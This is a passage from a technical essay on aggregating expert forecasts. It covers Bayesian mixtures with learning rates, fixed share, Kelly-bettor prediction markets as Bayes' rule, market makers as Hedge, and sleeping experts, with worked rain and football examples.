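The large gap between the first row and the next two comes from the curvature of the loss. If one expert forecasts 0 and the other forecasts 1 for a fair coin, each loses 0.5 per toss on average under squared loss, while a forecast of 0.5 loses only 0.25. The compromise beats both experts, so a regret bound is easy to meet here. Under absolute loss, |p − y|, every forecast loses 0.5 per toss on average. The better expert then finishes ahead of any forecaster by luck, by an amount that grows as √T, so absolute loss cannot be mixable. For such losses, *Aggregating Algorithm for Prediction of Packs* (2017) describes a more general version of the algorithm, which guarantees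 a total loss of at most C times the best expert's plus a constant, where C > 1.

Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, extended the result for squared loss to any finite number of outcomes and proved that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller constant. (They add up the squared errors for all outcomes, which doubles the loss used here when there are two outcomes, so their maximum learning rate is 1 and their constant is ln N.) They tested the algorithm on 6,473 English football matches, using the odds of eight bookmakers as expert forecasts, and on 10,087 tennis matches with four bookmakers. Throughout both runs, its total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker so far, even though some bookmakers forecast poorly. In the tennis data, the actual regret came near the theoretical maximum, so regret close to the bound can occur in practice.

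The guarantee is much less useful when there are many experts and little data. Dani, Madani and colleagues (2012), in *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions*, used forecasts of 1,319 American football games over five seasons from an online contest with between 625 and 2,231 entrants a season. An exponential-weights algorithm scored higher than the plain average of all forecasts in only two of the five seasons. They attribute this partly to bold contestants who did well in the early games, gained a lot of weight and then lost heavily. The contest deducted 400 points for each unit of squared loss, so the aggregating algorithm's regret bound of (ln N)/2 amounts to between 1,290 and 1,540 points a season. The plain average finished at most 920 points behind the top contestant in any season, so the bound gives no reason to prefer the algorithm to the average.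 The method that beat the average in all five seasons made no direct use of past results and gave more weight to contestants whose forecasts stayed close to the consensus.

### Learning more slowly than Bayes' rule

Adjusting the learning rate can also repair a misspecified Bayesian update. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression mixture had low log loss but poor squared error, and a rate below 1 largely corrected the latter. The only change to Bayes' rule is that the reasoner raises each hypothesis's likelihood, the probability it gave the data, to the power η before multiplying by the prior weight. Statisticians call the resulting weights a generalized, tempered or fractional posterior.

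For the fair coin and the two wrong hypotheses, 0.2 and 0.8, a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the odds after 55 heads and 45 tails from about a million to one to four to one. More generally, Jewson describes Bayes' rule as selecting the weights that minimize the hypotheses' average total log loss plus the relative entropy between the new weights and the prior. This description applies even if every hypothesis is false. The learning rate multiplies the loss term, so at a lower rate it takes more evidence to shift the weights equally far from the prior.

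The right rate depends on how the data really arise, which nobody knows beforehand. Grünwald and van Ommen estimate it with a procedure called Safe Bayes:

1. Choose a list of candidate rates, such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order and update the generalized posterior after each point.
3. At each point, record the average log loss of the hypotheses, weighted by the current posterior, instead of the log loss of their averaged forecast.
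4. Keep the rate with the lowest total.

Step 3 scores the mixture the way Hedge is scored, by the expected loss of following one hypothesis drawn at random according to the weights. This score is low only if most of the weight is on hypotheses that predict well on their own, which was not the case in the regression experiment. In an example with polynomial curves, the procedure chose a rate of about 0.4.

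The difference between the two scores is also a warning sign. For the two coin hypotheses at equal weights, the average log loss is 0.916 and the log loss of the averaged forecast is 0.693, a gap of 0.223 nats. With a fair coin, the weights repeatedly return to equality, and Grünwald and van Ommen argue that the total gap should grow roughly as √n over n tosses. They prove, under some technical conditions, that a Bayesian who trusts the model expects far slower growth. The natural Bayesian choice is the rate that minimizes the log loss of the averaged forecast, but that rate stays close to 1 and nothing improves.

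Averaging can still be the right choice. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend ordinary Bayes to anyone who cares only about log loss. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (2021) finds that when none of the hypotheses is true, a mixture that can make predictions outside the set of hypotheses typically has stronger guarantees than any method that must predict with a single hypothesis. The repair is for people who weight hypotheses by one loss but use the result for a different purpose.

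When a hypothesis is correct, slower learning raises the bound on the mixture's regret from ln(1/w) to ln(1/w)/η. With ten equally weighted hypotheses and η = 1/4, the bound is 9.2 nats instead of 2.3. In practice, slower learning may worsen predictions by less than this. Grünwald and van Ommen tested Safe Bayes with true coefficients drawn from the prior, a setting in which no method can beat ordinary Bayes on average. Safe Bayes usually chose an η of 1/2 or 1/4 and predicted only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

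A less obvious drawback is that the probabilities are no longer consistent over time. Take the three rain forecasters with equal weights and η = 1/2. The average probability they give to two wet days in a row is 0.31. If the reasoner forecasts one day at a time, it gives 0.5 for the first day and, after rain, 0.565 for the second. The product is only 0.283. A bookmaker who knows the rule can sell the reasoner a ticket that pays $1 if both days are wet for 31 cents, and spend 28.3 cents on first-day tickets that pay 56.5 cents if it rains. That payout is exactly enough to buy a $1 second-day ticket from the reasoner, which would cover the payout on the two-day ticket. The bookmaker gains 2.7 cents whatever the weather. With η = 1 the product is 0.31, and this guaranteed profit disappears.

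A lower rate also affects how fast the posterior converges more than what it converges to. According to *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026), if the ordinary and generalized posteriors both converge, they converge to the same hypotheses, even under misspecification. When the true chance of rain is 0.7, the forecast still converges to 0.8. A lower rate helps during the long period before convergence, or in problems where the ordinary posterior doesn't converge at all. Choosing the rate remains difficult. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines a recent proposal to choose it by comparing the data with the model's predictions, and proves that this check cannot be used to distinguish between rates in the standard linear model with Gaussian noise. Jewson adds that a single rate generally cannot correct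 the stated uncertainty about every quantity in a model at once.

### When the best expert changes

All of these bounds compare the reasoner with a single expert over the whole period, which is a poor standard if the seasons change. Suppose a Bayesian mixture starts with equal weights on two forecasters, one that always gives rain a probability of 0.2 and one that always gives it 0.8. After a wet season with 80 days of rain in 100, the odds in favour of the second forecaster are 4⁶⁰ to one. If the next season is dry, with rain on one day in five, the weights take about another 100 days to become equal again.

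Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share algorithm avoids the delay with one extra step. After each update, it takes a fixed fraction α of every expert's weight and divides the total equally among all the experts. With α = 0.01 and two forecasters, no weight can fall below 0.005, so the odds against the 0.2 forecaster never exceed 199 to one. Four dry days in a row are therefore enough to reverse them.

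*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) shows that fixed share is an ordinary Bayesian mixture whose hypotheses are sequences of experts. One sequence might be "0.8 for the first 100 days, then 0.2". The prior picks the first expert at random. On each later day it keeps the same expert with probability 1 − α, and otherwise draws again from the full list, which includes the current expert. Setting α = 0 gives the usual Bayesian mixture, and setting α = 1 gives a plain average of the experts that ignores their past performance.

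Two experts and 200 days give about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of experts, far too many to list. Under this prior, the next expert depends only on the current one, so the algorithm can pool all the sequences that currently use the same expert and keep just one weight per expert. Its running time is proportional to the number of experts times the number of rounds, as *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) points out.

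By the same inequality as before, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of any sequence of experts by at most ln(1/w), where w is now the prior weight of the sequence. For N experts, T rounds and m blocks in which the expert stays the same, w is at least N⁻ᵐ αᵐ⁻¹ (1 − α)ᵀ⁻ᵐ. With ten experts, 1,000 rounds and three switches, the bound is 29.6 nats if α equals the actual switching frequency of 3/999. The best sequence may predict far better than any single expert, so the reasoner can also do better than any single expert despite this added loss. But if α is 0.05, the bound is 69.3 nats, and for any fixed wrong value of α, the excess over the bound at the correct value grows in proportion to T. Koolen and de Rooij therefore also describe versions that learn α from the data or lower it over time.

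### Regret and truth

Much of the apparent contrast between Bayesian mixtures and expert algorithms comes from using different loss functions. The square-root bound applies to losses such as absolute error, where a compromise between two forecasts gains nothing, and to players who must follow one expert at a time. Under those conditions, a Bayesian faces the same 12.6 extra mistakes from the fair coin as any other player. Under log loss, an expert algorithm that averages forecasts with η = 1 computes the same numbers as a Bayesian mixture.

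There is still disagreement about what the weights mean. Koolen and de Rooij use Bayesian formulas throughout, but they do not treat the prior as a belief and make no assumptions about how the data arise. To them, a weight summarizes past performance. After seven wet days, the 0.8 forecaster has a weight of 0.96 with η = 1, where regret is at most 1.1 nats, and 0.83 with η = 1/2, where it is at most 2.2 nats. The theory of regret does not imply that either weight is the probability that this forecaster is right. Only someone who believes the prior, including its assumption that one of the three forecasters is correct, can interpret 0.96 as that probability.

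*Optimizing the Preconditioner* (2026) observes that if one of the experts represents doing nothing, Hedge's regret bound is a safety guarantee that the learner will never do much worse than that baseline. The guarantee is only as good as the baseline and the loss. It holds even if every expert is wrong, so low regret is not evidence that any expert is right.

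## When a betting market reproduces Bayes' rule

A Bayesian mixture or Hedge has to compute and store a weight for every expert. A betting market doesn't, because forecasters who win their bets have more money to stake on the next one, and therefore more influence on the price. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that if every trader follows the Kelly betting rule, each trader's share of the money changes exactly as an expert's weight does under Bayes' rule.

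### How much to stake

The Kelly rule sets the fraction of wealth that a trader stakes on each bet. A trader who maximizes expected wealth stakes everything on every favourable bet and will almost certainly go broke eventually. One who always stakes the same small sum gives up compound growth. In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs proposed maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth instead, an idea that *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) traces to Bernoulli. In the limit of many bets, a Kelly bettor ends up, with probability 1, richer than an otherwise identical trader who stakes differently.

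Suppose a trader has W dollars and gives rain a probability of p, and a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs m. After buying n tickets, the trader will have W + n(1 − m) if it rains and W − nm if it stays dry. A negative n means selling. The expected logarithm of wealth,

p ln(W + n(1 − m)) + (1 − p) ln(W − nm),

is highest at

n = W(p − m) / (m(1 − m)).

A buyer therefore spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth, and a seller risks a fraction (m − p)/m.

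Suppose the three rain forecasters each have $100, and a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 50 cents. The 0.8 forecaster stakes 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of its $100 and buys 120 tickets for $60. The 0.2 forecaster also stakes 60% and sells 120 tickets, while the 0.5 forecaster does nothing. Purchases match sales, so 50 cents is the market price. If it rains, the 0.8 forecaster has $160, the 0.5 forecaster $100 and the 0.2 forecaster $40. Their shares of the money are 8/15, 5/15 and 2/15, which are the Bayesian weights after one wet day.

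The next day, purchases and sales balance at 62 cents, which matches the mixture's second forecast. At that price, the 0.8 forecaster buys 122.2 tickets. The 0.5 forecaster sells 50.9 because the price is now above its forecast, and the 0.2 forecaster sells the other 71.3.

### Why money follows Bayes' rule

The general proof takes two steps. The market clears when the traders' n add up to zero. Every n has the same divisor, m(1 − m), so this condition reduces to Σ Wᵢ(pᵢ − m) = 0. If wᵢ is trader i's share of all the money, the price is therefore

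m = Σ wᵢpᵢ,

the average belief weighted by wealth. Putting n back into the formulas for final wealth shows that rain multiplies a trader's wealth by p/m and a dry day multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − m). Bayes' rule changes an expert's weight by the same factors, with the mixture's forecast in place of m.

The result looks less surprising if the traders pool their money. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) restates Kelly's original finding that at fair odds, whatever they are, a bettor should spread all their wealth over the outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities. The 0.8 forecaster bets $80 on rain and $20 on a dry day, the 0.5 forecaster bets $50 on each, and the 0.2 forecaster bets $20 on rain and $80 on a dry day. If it rains, the $300 pool is split in proportion to the bets on rain, so the forecasters again end up with $160, $100 and $40. This version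 works for any number of outcomes.

Over a long record, each trader's wealth grows by a factor of exp(L − Lᵢ), where L is the total log loss of the market price and Lᵢ is the trader's own. No trader can own more than all the money, so L exceeds Lᵢ by at most ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is now the trader's initial share. This is the same regret bound as the mixture's, and it also holds against an adversary. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for expected growth. Per bet, a Kelly bettor's log wealth grows on average by the relative entropy between the truth and the price, minus the relative entropy between the truth and the bettor's belief, so the bettor gets richer on average when that belief is closer to the truth than the price is.

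Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and with beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The bettors bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. Over 150 rounds the price followed the observed frequency very closely, although no bettor changed their beliefs. The event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, after which bettors with beliefs near 2/3 were the richest, and wealth plotted against belief had the shape of a Beta distribution with parameters 11 and 6. This is the posterior of a Bayesian who starts with every probability equally likely and sees 10 successes in 15 trials. Its mean is 11/17, or about 0.647, which is the forecast that Laplace's rule gives.

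Part of this holds even if some people in the market aren't Kelly bettors. Rain multiplies a Kelly bettor's wealth by p/m regardless of how the price m is set, so the relative wealth of any two Kelly bettors still follows Bayes' rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues found the same in their simulations.

### What the proof assumes

A betting market fully reproduces Bayes' rule only if all traders have logarithmic utility, take the price as given and keep their beliefs fixed, and no money enters or leaves the market.

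The assumption about money is the easiest to relax. A gift to one trader raises that trader's weight without any evidence. But if an organizer taxes every trader 1% of their wealth each day and shares the proceeds equally, the redistribution is the fixed-share step with α = 0.01. The price then still equals the forecast of a Bayesian mixture, but the mixture is over sequences of traders instead of individual traders.

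Taking the price as given is realistic only when each trader is small. In the first day's market, if the 0.8 forecaster bought 96 tickets instead of 120 and the other two behaved as before, the price would settle at 47 cents and the 0.8 forecaster's expected log wealth would rise from 4.798 to 4.815. The price would then give the 0.8 forecaster too little weight.

#### Cautious traders and traders who learn from the price

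Many practitioners stake only a fixed fraction λ of the amount given by Kelly's formula, because full Kelly betting is dangerous for anyone who overestimates their edge. Suppose a trader believes the probability is 0.8, the price is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.65. The trader is right that the ticket is underpriced, but their log wealth falls by an average of 0.015 a day at full Kelly, while at half Kelly (λ = 0.5) it rises by 0.046.

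Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a fractional Kelly bettor behaves like a full Kelly bettor with the belief λp + (1 − λ)m. Betting cautiously therefore amounts to learning from the price by moving one's belief part of the way towards it. The fraction λ can represent confidence. If a trader's belief rests on t observations and the trader thinks the price reflects t′ others, under standard assumptions λ should be t/(t + t′).

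When traders bet different fractions λ of the full Kelly amount, the price is an average of their beliefs weighted by λ times wealth. When all use the same λ, the weights reduce to wealth alone, as under full Kelly betting, but money moves between traders more slowly. With λ = 1/2, a wet first day raises the three forecasters' price from 0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.62 under full Kelly betting and 0.565 under Bayes' rule with a learning rate of 1/2.

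On a wet day, a fractional Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied by λp/m + (1 − λ), which is at least (p/m)^λ, and the corresponding inequality holds on dry days. By the earlier argument about the total amount of money, the market's regret is therefore at most ln(1/w)/λ, the same bound as for a Bayesian mixture with a learning rate of λ. For 100 equally rich traders, the limit is 23 nats when λ = 0.2, compared with 4.6 when λ = 1.

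In a simulation with those settings, the price kept fluctuating even as the observed frequency settled near 0.5. The price closely followed a discounted frequency in which each round counted 0.96 times as much as the one after it, so a round's influence halved about every 17 rounds. Beygelzimer and colleagues chose 0.96 by hand to fit the curve rather than deriving it. After 69 successes in 150 rounds, wealth was spread much more evenly than the Bayesian posterior.

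A trader who thinks the price already contains everyone's information should set λ to zero and not trade. If everyone did this, there would be no trades for the price to reflect. Still, deferring to the crowd is often sensible. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online contest in which the plain average of all forecasts outperformed 99.7% of the participants. They suggest that a trader treat "my own belief" and "the price" as two experts and learn λ from their results. Starting with equal weights, the trader would end up with at least half as much money as the better of two alternatives, staying out or betting full Kelly.

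#### Traders who ignore risk

A risk-neutral trader cares only about expected money, so they stake everything on whichever side looks favourable. Let B be the share of all money held by traders who think rain is more likely than the price m implies. They buy B/m tickets and the others sell (1 − B)/(1 − m), so trades balance only when m = B. The price then depends on how much money is on each side, not on how far traders' beliefs are from the price. If traders with 60% of the money believe 0.61 and the rest believe 0, the price is 0.60, although the wealth-weighted average belief is 0.37. Kets, Pennock and colleagues credit this result to Manski in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*.

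These traders also go bankrupt quickly. On the first day, the 0.8 and 0.2 forecasters bet their full $100 against each other at 50 cents, while the 0.5 forecaster has no reason to bet. If it rains, the 0.8 forecaster has $200 and the 0.2 forecaster has nothing. The next price is 67 cents, and the two remaining forecasters bet everything against each other. Whatever the weather, one forecaster owns all the money after two days, and the others have nothing left to bet even if later evidence favors them.

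### Which traders survive

Economists call the long-run shift of money from some traders to others market selection. According to Kets and colleagues, Blume and Easley (2006) and Sandroni (2000) showed that the surviving traders have the most accurate beliefs if they can bet on every contingency, plan their spending and investment optimally over an unlimited future, and discount the future at the same rate. In a 1990 model by De Long and colleagues, however, traders with wrong beliefs survive because they take more risk and so earn higher expected returns.

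Kets and colleagues study simpler traders, who bet repeatedly on one kind of event and never change their beliefs. One trader believes the event has probability 0.3, another believes 0.8, and the true probability is 0.6. If both bet full Kelly, the 0.8 trader eventually gets all the money and the price converges to 0.8. The 0.3 trader wins instead if the true probability is below 0.561, where the two beliefs have equal expected log loss. When no expert is right, a Bayesian mixture likewise converges to the expert with the lowest expected log loss.

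The outcome changes when both traders stake only 1% of the Kelly amount. In simulations of 100,000 rounds, both survived, and the price averaged 0.6 over the last 10,000. The 0.3 trader held about 40% of the money on average and the 0.8 trader about 60%, which is the only split that makes the average price correct. When a third trader with a belief of 0.5 was added, all three survived at 1% stakes. As the stakes rose, the 0.3 trader disappeared first, and at full Kelly only the 0.5 trader was left. Kets and colleagues prove that if the true probability lies outside the range of two traders' beliefs, only the trader whose belief is closer to it survives, however small the bets.

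So very cautious traders can find the kind of blend that Bayes' rule misses. If two traders believe 0.5 and 0.8 and the true chance of rain is 0.7, the same formula gives them one third and two thirds of the money. Kets and colleagues only conjecture this result for very small bets, based on their simulations. The result also concerns the long run. With two equally rich traders and λ = 0.01, the regret limit is 69 nats instead of 0.69, which allows the market to learn very slowly at first.

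### Automated market makers and Hedge

A market of Kelly bettors requires traders on both sides at the same moment. Robin Hanson's automated market makers remove this requirement by offering a price to anyone at any time and adjusting it after every trade. Under his logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the probability of the outcome that occurs from p to p′ receives b ln(p′/p), where b sets the size of the stakes. With b = $100, raising the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.8 earns $47.00 if it rains and costs $91.63 if it stays dry.

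The payment is b times the reduction in the market's log loss. Log loss is strictly proper, so a risk-neutral trader with enough money moves the price all the way to their own belief. The intermediate prices cancel when the payments to successive traders are added, so the market maker's total loss depends only on the first and last prices. With N outcomes that start out equally likely, that loss is at most b ln N, or $69.31 in the rain market.

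The same rule can be written in terms of tickets. If traders hold qᵢ tickets on outcome i, they have paid the market maker a total of C(q) − C(0), where

C(q) = b ln Σ exp(qᵢ/b),

and the price of a ticket on outcome i is exp(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes.

Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, turn this market into an expert algorithm. They imagine one kind of ticket for each expert instead of each outcome. Whenever expert i loses ℓᵢ, an imaginary trader sells the market maker εℓᵢ of that expert's tickets, where ε is a small positive number. After several rounds qᵢ = −εLᵢ, so the ticket prices are proportional to exp(−εLᵢ/b). These are Hedge's weights with equal priors and a learning rate of η = ε/b.

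The market maker's limited loss now gives a limit on regret. In total, the market maker has paid C(0) − C(q) for the tickets, which by the formula for C is ε times Hedge's total mix loss. If tickets of kind i pay out, the market maker receives εLᵢ. The difference cannot exceed b ln N, and dividing by ε gives

total mix loss ≤ Lᵢ + (ln N)/η,

which is the first step in Hedge's regret bound. For the second step, Chen and Vaughan limit how far the price can move during one trade, and obtain a regret of at most 2√(T ln N). For ten weather services and 1,000 mornings this is 96, compared with 33.9 from Hoeffding's inequality.

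Chen and Vaughan's method covers many other market makers. If prices are never negative and always add up to 1, the market maker can lose at most B, and φ limits how fast prices respond to trades, the corresponding algorithm's regret is at most √(2BφT). When the cost function C is convex, the algorithm belongs to a family called Follow the Regularized Leader. In each round, such an algorithm chooses the weights that minimize the weighted total of past losses plus a penalty that keeps the weights from changing too abruptly. Choosing a cost function amounts to choosing the penalty. Hedge's penalty favours even weights, measured by entropy. They also prove that, under mild conditions, each strictly proper scoring rule corresponds to one such market.

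This equivalence differs from the Kelly result because a market maker's price moves with each trade, before anyone knows the outcome, while money moves between Kelly bettors when outcomes arrive. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (2014) points out that Chen and Vaughan do not model the traders directly. Their theorem therefore does not imply that real market prices are accurate, and the latest price may be little more than the last trader's opinion.

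Frongillo and colleagues model Kelly bettors who arrive one at a time, in random order, and trade with a market maker. The price fluctuates around the mean belief, and its running average usually estimates that mean better than the latest price does. They tested this with beliefs from a survey about US state elections, using 100 trades and 20 runs per setting. They varied a parameter b, where a larger b means each trade moves the price less. In a state where the mean belief was 0.26, the running average was much more reliable than the latest price when b was 1. When b was 10, the latest price was better, but only early in trading.

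### A test on football forecasts

Dani and colleagues included a simulated market in their comparison of methods on American football forecasts. Each contestant became a trader with logarithmic utility who moved halfway from their own forecast to the market price before betting, which is equivalent to half-Kelly betting. The contest awards points based on squared loss, and more points are better.

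| Season | Contestants | Best contestant | Plain average | Exponential weights | Simulated market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 625 | 3,185 | 2,561 | 2,801 | 3,090 |
| 2001 | 786 | 3,445 | 2,574 | 2,541 | 2,482 |
| 2002 | 1,257 | 3,339 | 2,562 | 2,406 | 2,381 |
| 2003 | 1,969 | 4,218 | 3,298 | 3,343 | 3,397 |
| 2004 | 2,231 | 3,747 | 3,371 | 3,099 | 3,203 |

The market beat the plain average in two of the five seasons, the same two in which exponential weights did. Its five-season total was slightly higher than the average's, 14,553 against 14,366, but only because of a large lead in 2000. In 2003 the organizers also entered the prices of two real betting markets, TradeSports and NewsFutures, in the contest. These markets finished sixth and eighth with 3,389 and 3,359 points, very close to the simulated market's score.

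The plain average is hard to beat here because averaging cancels out overconfidence. In every season, more than half the contestants finished with a negative score, mostly because they gave extreme probabilities too often. Yet in 2000, the average forecast of the contestants who finished below zero would have scored 1,763 points and come 33rd.

Dani and colleagues warn that their market has no worst-case guarantee. A trader who is certain of an outcome bets everything on it, and is permanently out of the market if it doesn't happen. An adversary could ruin one trader in the first game and then make that trader the only good forecaster for the rest of the season. This seems to contradict the theorem that a Kelly market's regret against every trader is at most ln(1/w).

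The two statements are compatible because the theorem is about log loss. A forecaster who once gave a probability of zero to something that happened has infinite log loss, however good their later predictions are, so the market's log loss cannot be higher. The same mistake adds only 1 to a forecaster's squared loss, or 400 points in this contest. A contestant ruined this way could still have the best record, and the market's squared-loss regret against that contestant could grow without limit. Keeping all forecasts between 0.01 and 0.99 would prevent this ruin and limit the log loss on any game to 4.6 nats.

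The warning also applies more to full Kelly bettors than to the traders in the simulation. A trader who starts out certain but moves their belief halfway to the market price is no longer certain, and so stakes only half their money.

### Bankrolls as scores

If wealth measures past accuracy, it can also be used to compare forecasters. Beuoy uses it for forecasts that change during an event, such as a basketball team's chance of winning. Bob and Alice each start with $50 and update their forecasts for the home team every quarter. Bob's forecasts are 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, and Alice's are 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. They have the same average log loss and the same average squared loss. But if they bet against each other as Kelly bettors and adjust their bets after each update, Alice ends up with $59.45 and Bob with $40.55. Each time they disagreed, Bob switched to Alice's forecast at the next update.

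Alice wins this money whether or not the home team wins, because all bets cancel once the two agree. The score is therefore available before the game ends, but two forecasters can also reward each other for converging on the same mistake.

Beuoy tested the method on 10,000 simulated games in which the first side to reach 100 points with a lead of two wins. When one model was correct and the other gave too much weight to the last ten points played, the correct model finished with more money in 96.0% of games. It had the lower average squared loss in 80.2% and the lower average log loss in 73.1%. But when the true chance of winning each point was 0.53 and the wrong model used 0.50, the correct model had the larger bankroll in 76.3% of games and the lower average loss, by either measure, in 80.5%. Carrying the money over from game to game made bankrolls more accurate, and after 50 games they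 were at least as accurate as the average losses in 108 of 110 combinations of true and false models.

Beuoy also let his own basketball model bet against one from the website FiveThirtyEight over the 84 games of the 2023 NBA playoffs. FiveThirtyEight's share of the money rose by 13.8 percentage points. Late in the contest, a last-second basket moved that share from 47% to 69%. Just before the shot, FiveThirtyEight had given the winning team a 19% chance, while Beuoy's model had given it 5%.

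Grady and colleagues apply the idea to language models with KellyBench, a benchmark that gives a model a bankroll and historical data and has it bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The score is the change in log wealth. Every model they tested in spring 2026 lost money on average. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and only three of 25 runs made a profit. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, so even a model whose forecasts matched the market's would lose money if it bet heavily. The score therefore depends on both forecasting skill and the ability to recognize when not to bet.

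Even when there is no margin, a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can expect to lose money. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, consider an event whose three outcomes have true probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The market prices are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and the forecaster's probabilities are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The forecaster has a lower expected squared loss than the market but, betting full Kelly, expects to lose 28 cents per dollar. This happens because Kelly betting rewards low log loss, and the forecaster's expected log loss is higher than the market's, at 2.73 nats against 2.09.

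For squared loss, Gu and colleagues derive a different rule, under which the forecaster buys 2(p − m) tickets on each outcome, or sells if this number is negative. The expected profit is the forecaster's advantage in squared loss, plus the squared distance between the forecasts and the prices, minus the cost of moving the price. In the example, the expected profit is 14 cents.

Gu and colleagues tested several betting rules on 94,453 forecasts that 18 language models made for events on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, assuming that the bets would not move the price. For the five forecasters they report in most detail, the squared-loss rule returned between 7% and 39%, although the lowest figure was not clearly different from zero. Under full Kelly betting, four of the five lost nearly all their money, and the fifth had a huge gain, but the margin of error was too wide for that gain to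 mean much. They attribute these results to Kelly's sensitivity to badly calibrated probabilities. Two of the five had a higher squared loss than the market but still made money with the squared-loss rule, because their forecasts were far enough from the price. A profit therefore does not prove that a forecaster is more accurate than the market.

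## Experts that predict only part of the data

A Bayesian mixture weights each expert according to its total log loss, so an expert that predicts part of the data perfectly can still lose almost all its weight. Suppose a sequence of bits has a 0 at every even position. Expert A gives 0 a probability of 1 at even positions and 0.5 at odd positions. Expert B predicts every odd bit perfectly but gives 0 a probability of only 0.6 at even positions. For each pair of bits, A loses ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and B loses −ln 0.6, or 0.51 nats. Each pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of B by 1.2, and the mixture converges to B.

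With equal starting weights, the mixture gives 0 a probability of 0.73 at the first even position. This probability then falls towards 0.6 and stays there, even though the pattern never fails. The mixture's regret does not reflect this problem. It never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), because the best single expert, B, also forecasts 0.6 at even positions.

A loses its weight at the odd positions. It has no information about those bits, but a complete expert must give a probability in every round, so A gives 0.5, and Bayes' rule treats that as a claim that the bits are random. The essay *a simple explanation of incomplete models* illustrates the problem with a magician who uses one trick for odd-numbered coin flips and another for even-numbered ones. Ten friends each offer forecasts, and perhaps no friend knows both tricks. A mixture over ordered pairs of friends includes the right combination,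 but it has 100 hypotheses instead of ten, and three tricks would require 1,000. Splitting each friend's forecasts into one hypothesis for odd flips and one for even flips, each guessing 50:50 on the other flips, requires only 20 hypotheses, but it fails for the same reason A does.

### Experts that may stay silent

A specialist, or sleeping expert, is an expert that may make no forecast in some rounds. *Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences* (2017) traces the idea to a 1997 paper by Yoav Freund and colleagues. When a specialist makes no forecast, the mixture usually updates the specialist's weight as if it had made the same forecast as the aggregate.

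Let q be the probability that the aggregate gives to the outcome, and let the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If every silent expert also gives the outcome probability q, the weighted average becomes

q = Σ wᵢpᵢ + q Σ wⱼ,

where i runs over the experts that speak and j over the silent ones. Solving for q gives

q = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

with both sums over the experts that speak. Silent experts thus have no influence on the forecast. Bayes' rule multiplies a silent expert's weight by q/q = 1, so silence costs it nothing.

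After any number of rounds, a specialist's weight equals its starting weight w times the product of p/q over the rounds in which it spoke. This weight cannot exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives

Σ (−ln q) ≤ Σ (−ln p) + ln(1/w),

where both sums cover only the rounds in which the specialist spoke. This is the mixture's usual regret bound, restricted to those rounds.

Suppose we add a specialist to A and B. It gives 0 a probability of 1 at even positions and makes no prediction at odd ones, and each of the three experts starts with a weight of 1/3. The specialist has zero loss, so the aggregate's total loss over all even positions is at most ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

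| Even position | Probability of 0 from A and B | Probability of 0 with the specialist added |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.733 | 0.822 |
| 5th | 0.678 | 0.891 |
| 10th | 0.635 | 0.978 |
| 50th | 0.600 | 1.000 |

The specialist leaves the forecasts at odd positions unchanged. The weights of A and B relative to each other still follow Bayes' rule, so these forecasts converge to B's perfect ones. The aggregate eventually predicts the whole sequence, which neither A nor B could do.

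Specialists also solve the magician problem. Each friend becomes two specialists, one for odd flips and one for even flips. These 20 specialists produce exactly the same forecasts as a uniform mixture over the 100 pairs.

In a market of Kelly bettors, a silent specialist is a trader whose belief equals the price, so it does not trade and keeps its money. Expert A has to bet against B on every odd bit and keeps losing. If the three traders start with $100 each, the specialist owns 96% of the money after ten pairs of bits. A single 1 at an even position would make the specialist lose all its money, as it would any trader who is certain of a 0. Lowering its probability of a 0 to 0.99 would prevent this and raise the limit on the aggregate's loss by only 0.01 nats per even position.

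The same rule works for other losses. Mourtada and Maillard assign the aggregate's loss to an expert that makes no prediction. For mixable losses, *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) gives a guarantee that compares the learner with each expert only over the rounds in which that expert predicts. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) applies the rule to weather forecasting.

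Somebody still has to decide when each specialist predicts. If nobody knows when an expert is reliable, Mourtada and Maillard give it two weights, one for being awake and one for being asleep, and move weight between them with fixed transition probabilities. When the same few models take turns at being best, it helps to mix a little of every past set of weights into the current one. This update rule did not look Bayesian at first, but in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth use specialists to derive it from a Bayesian mixture.

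### Patterns and the universal mixture

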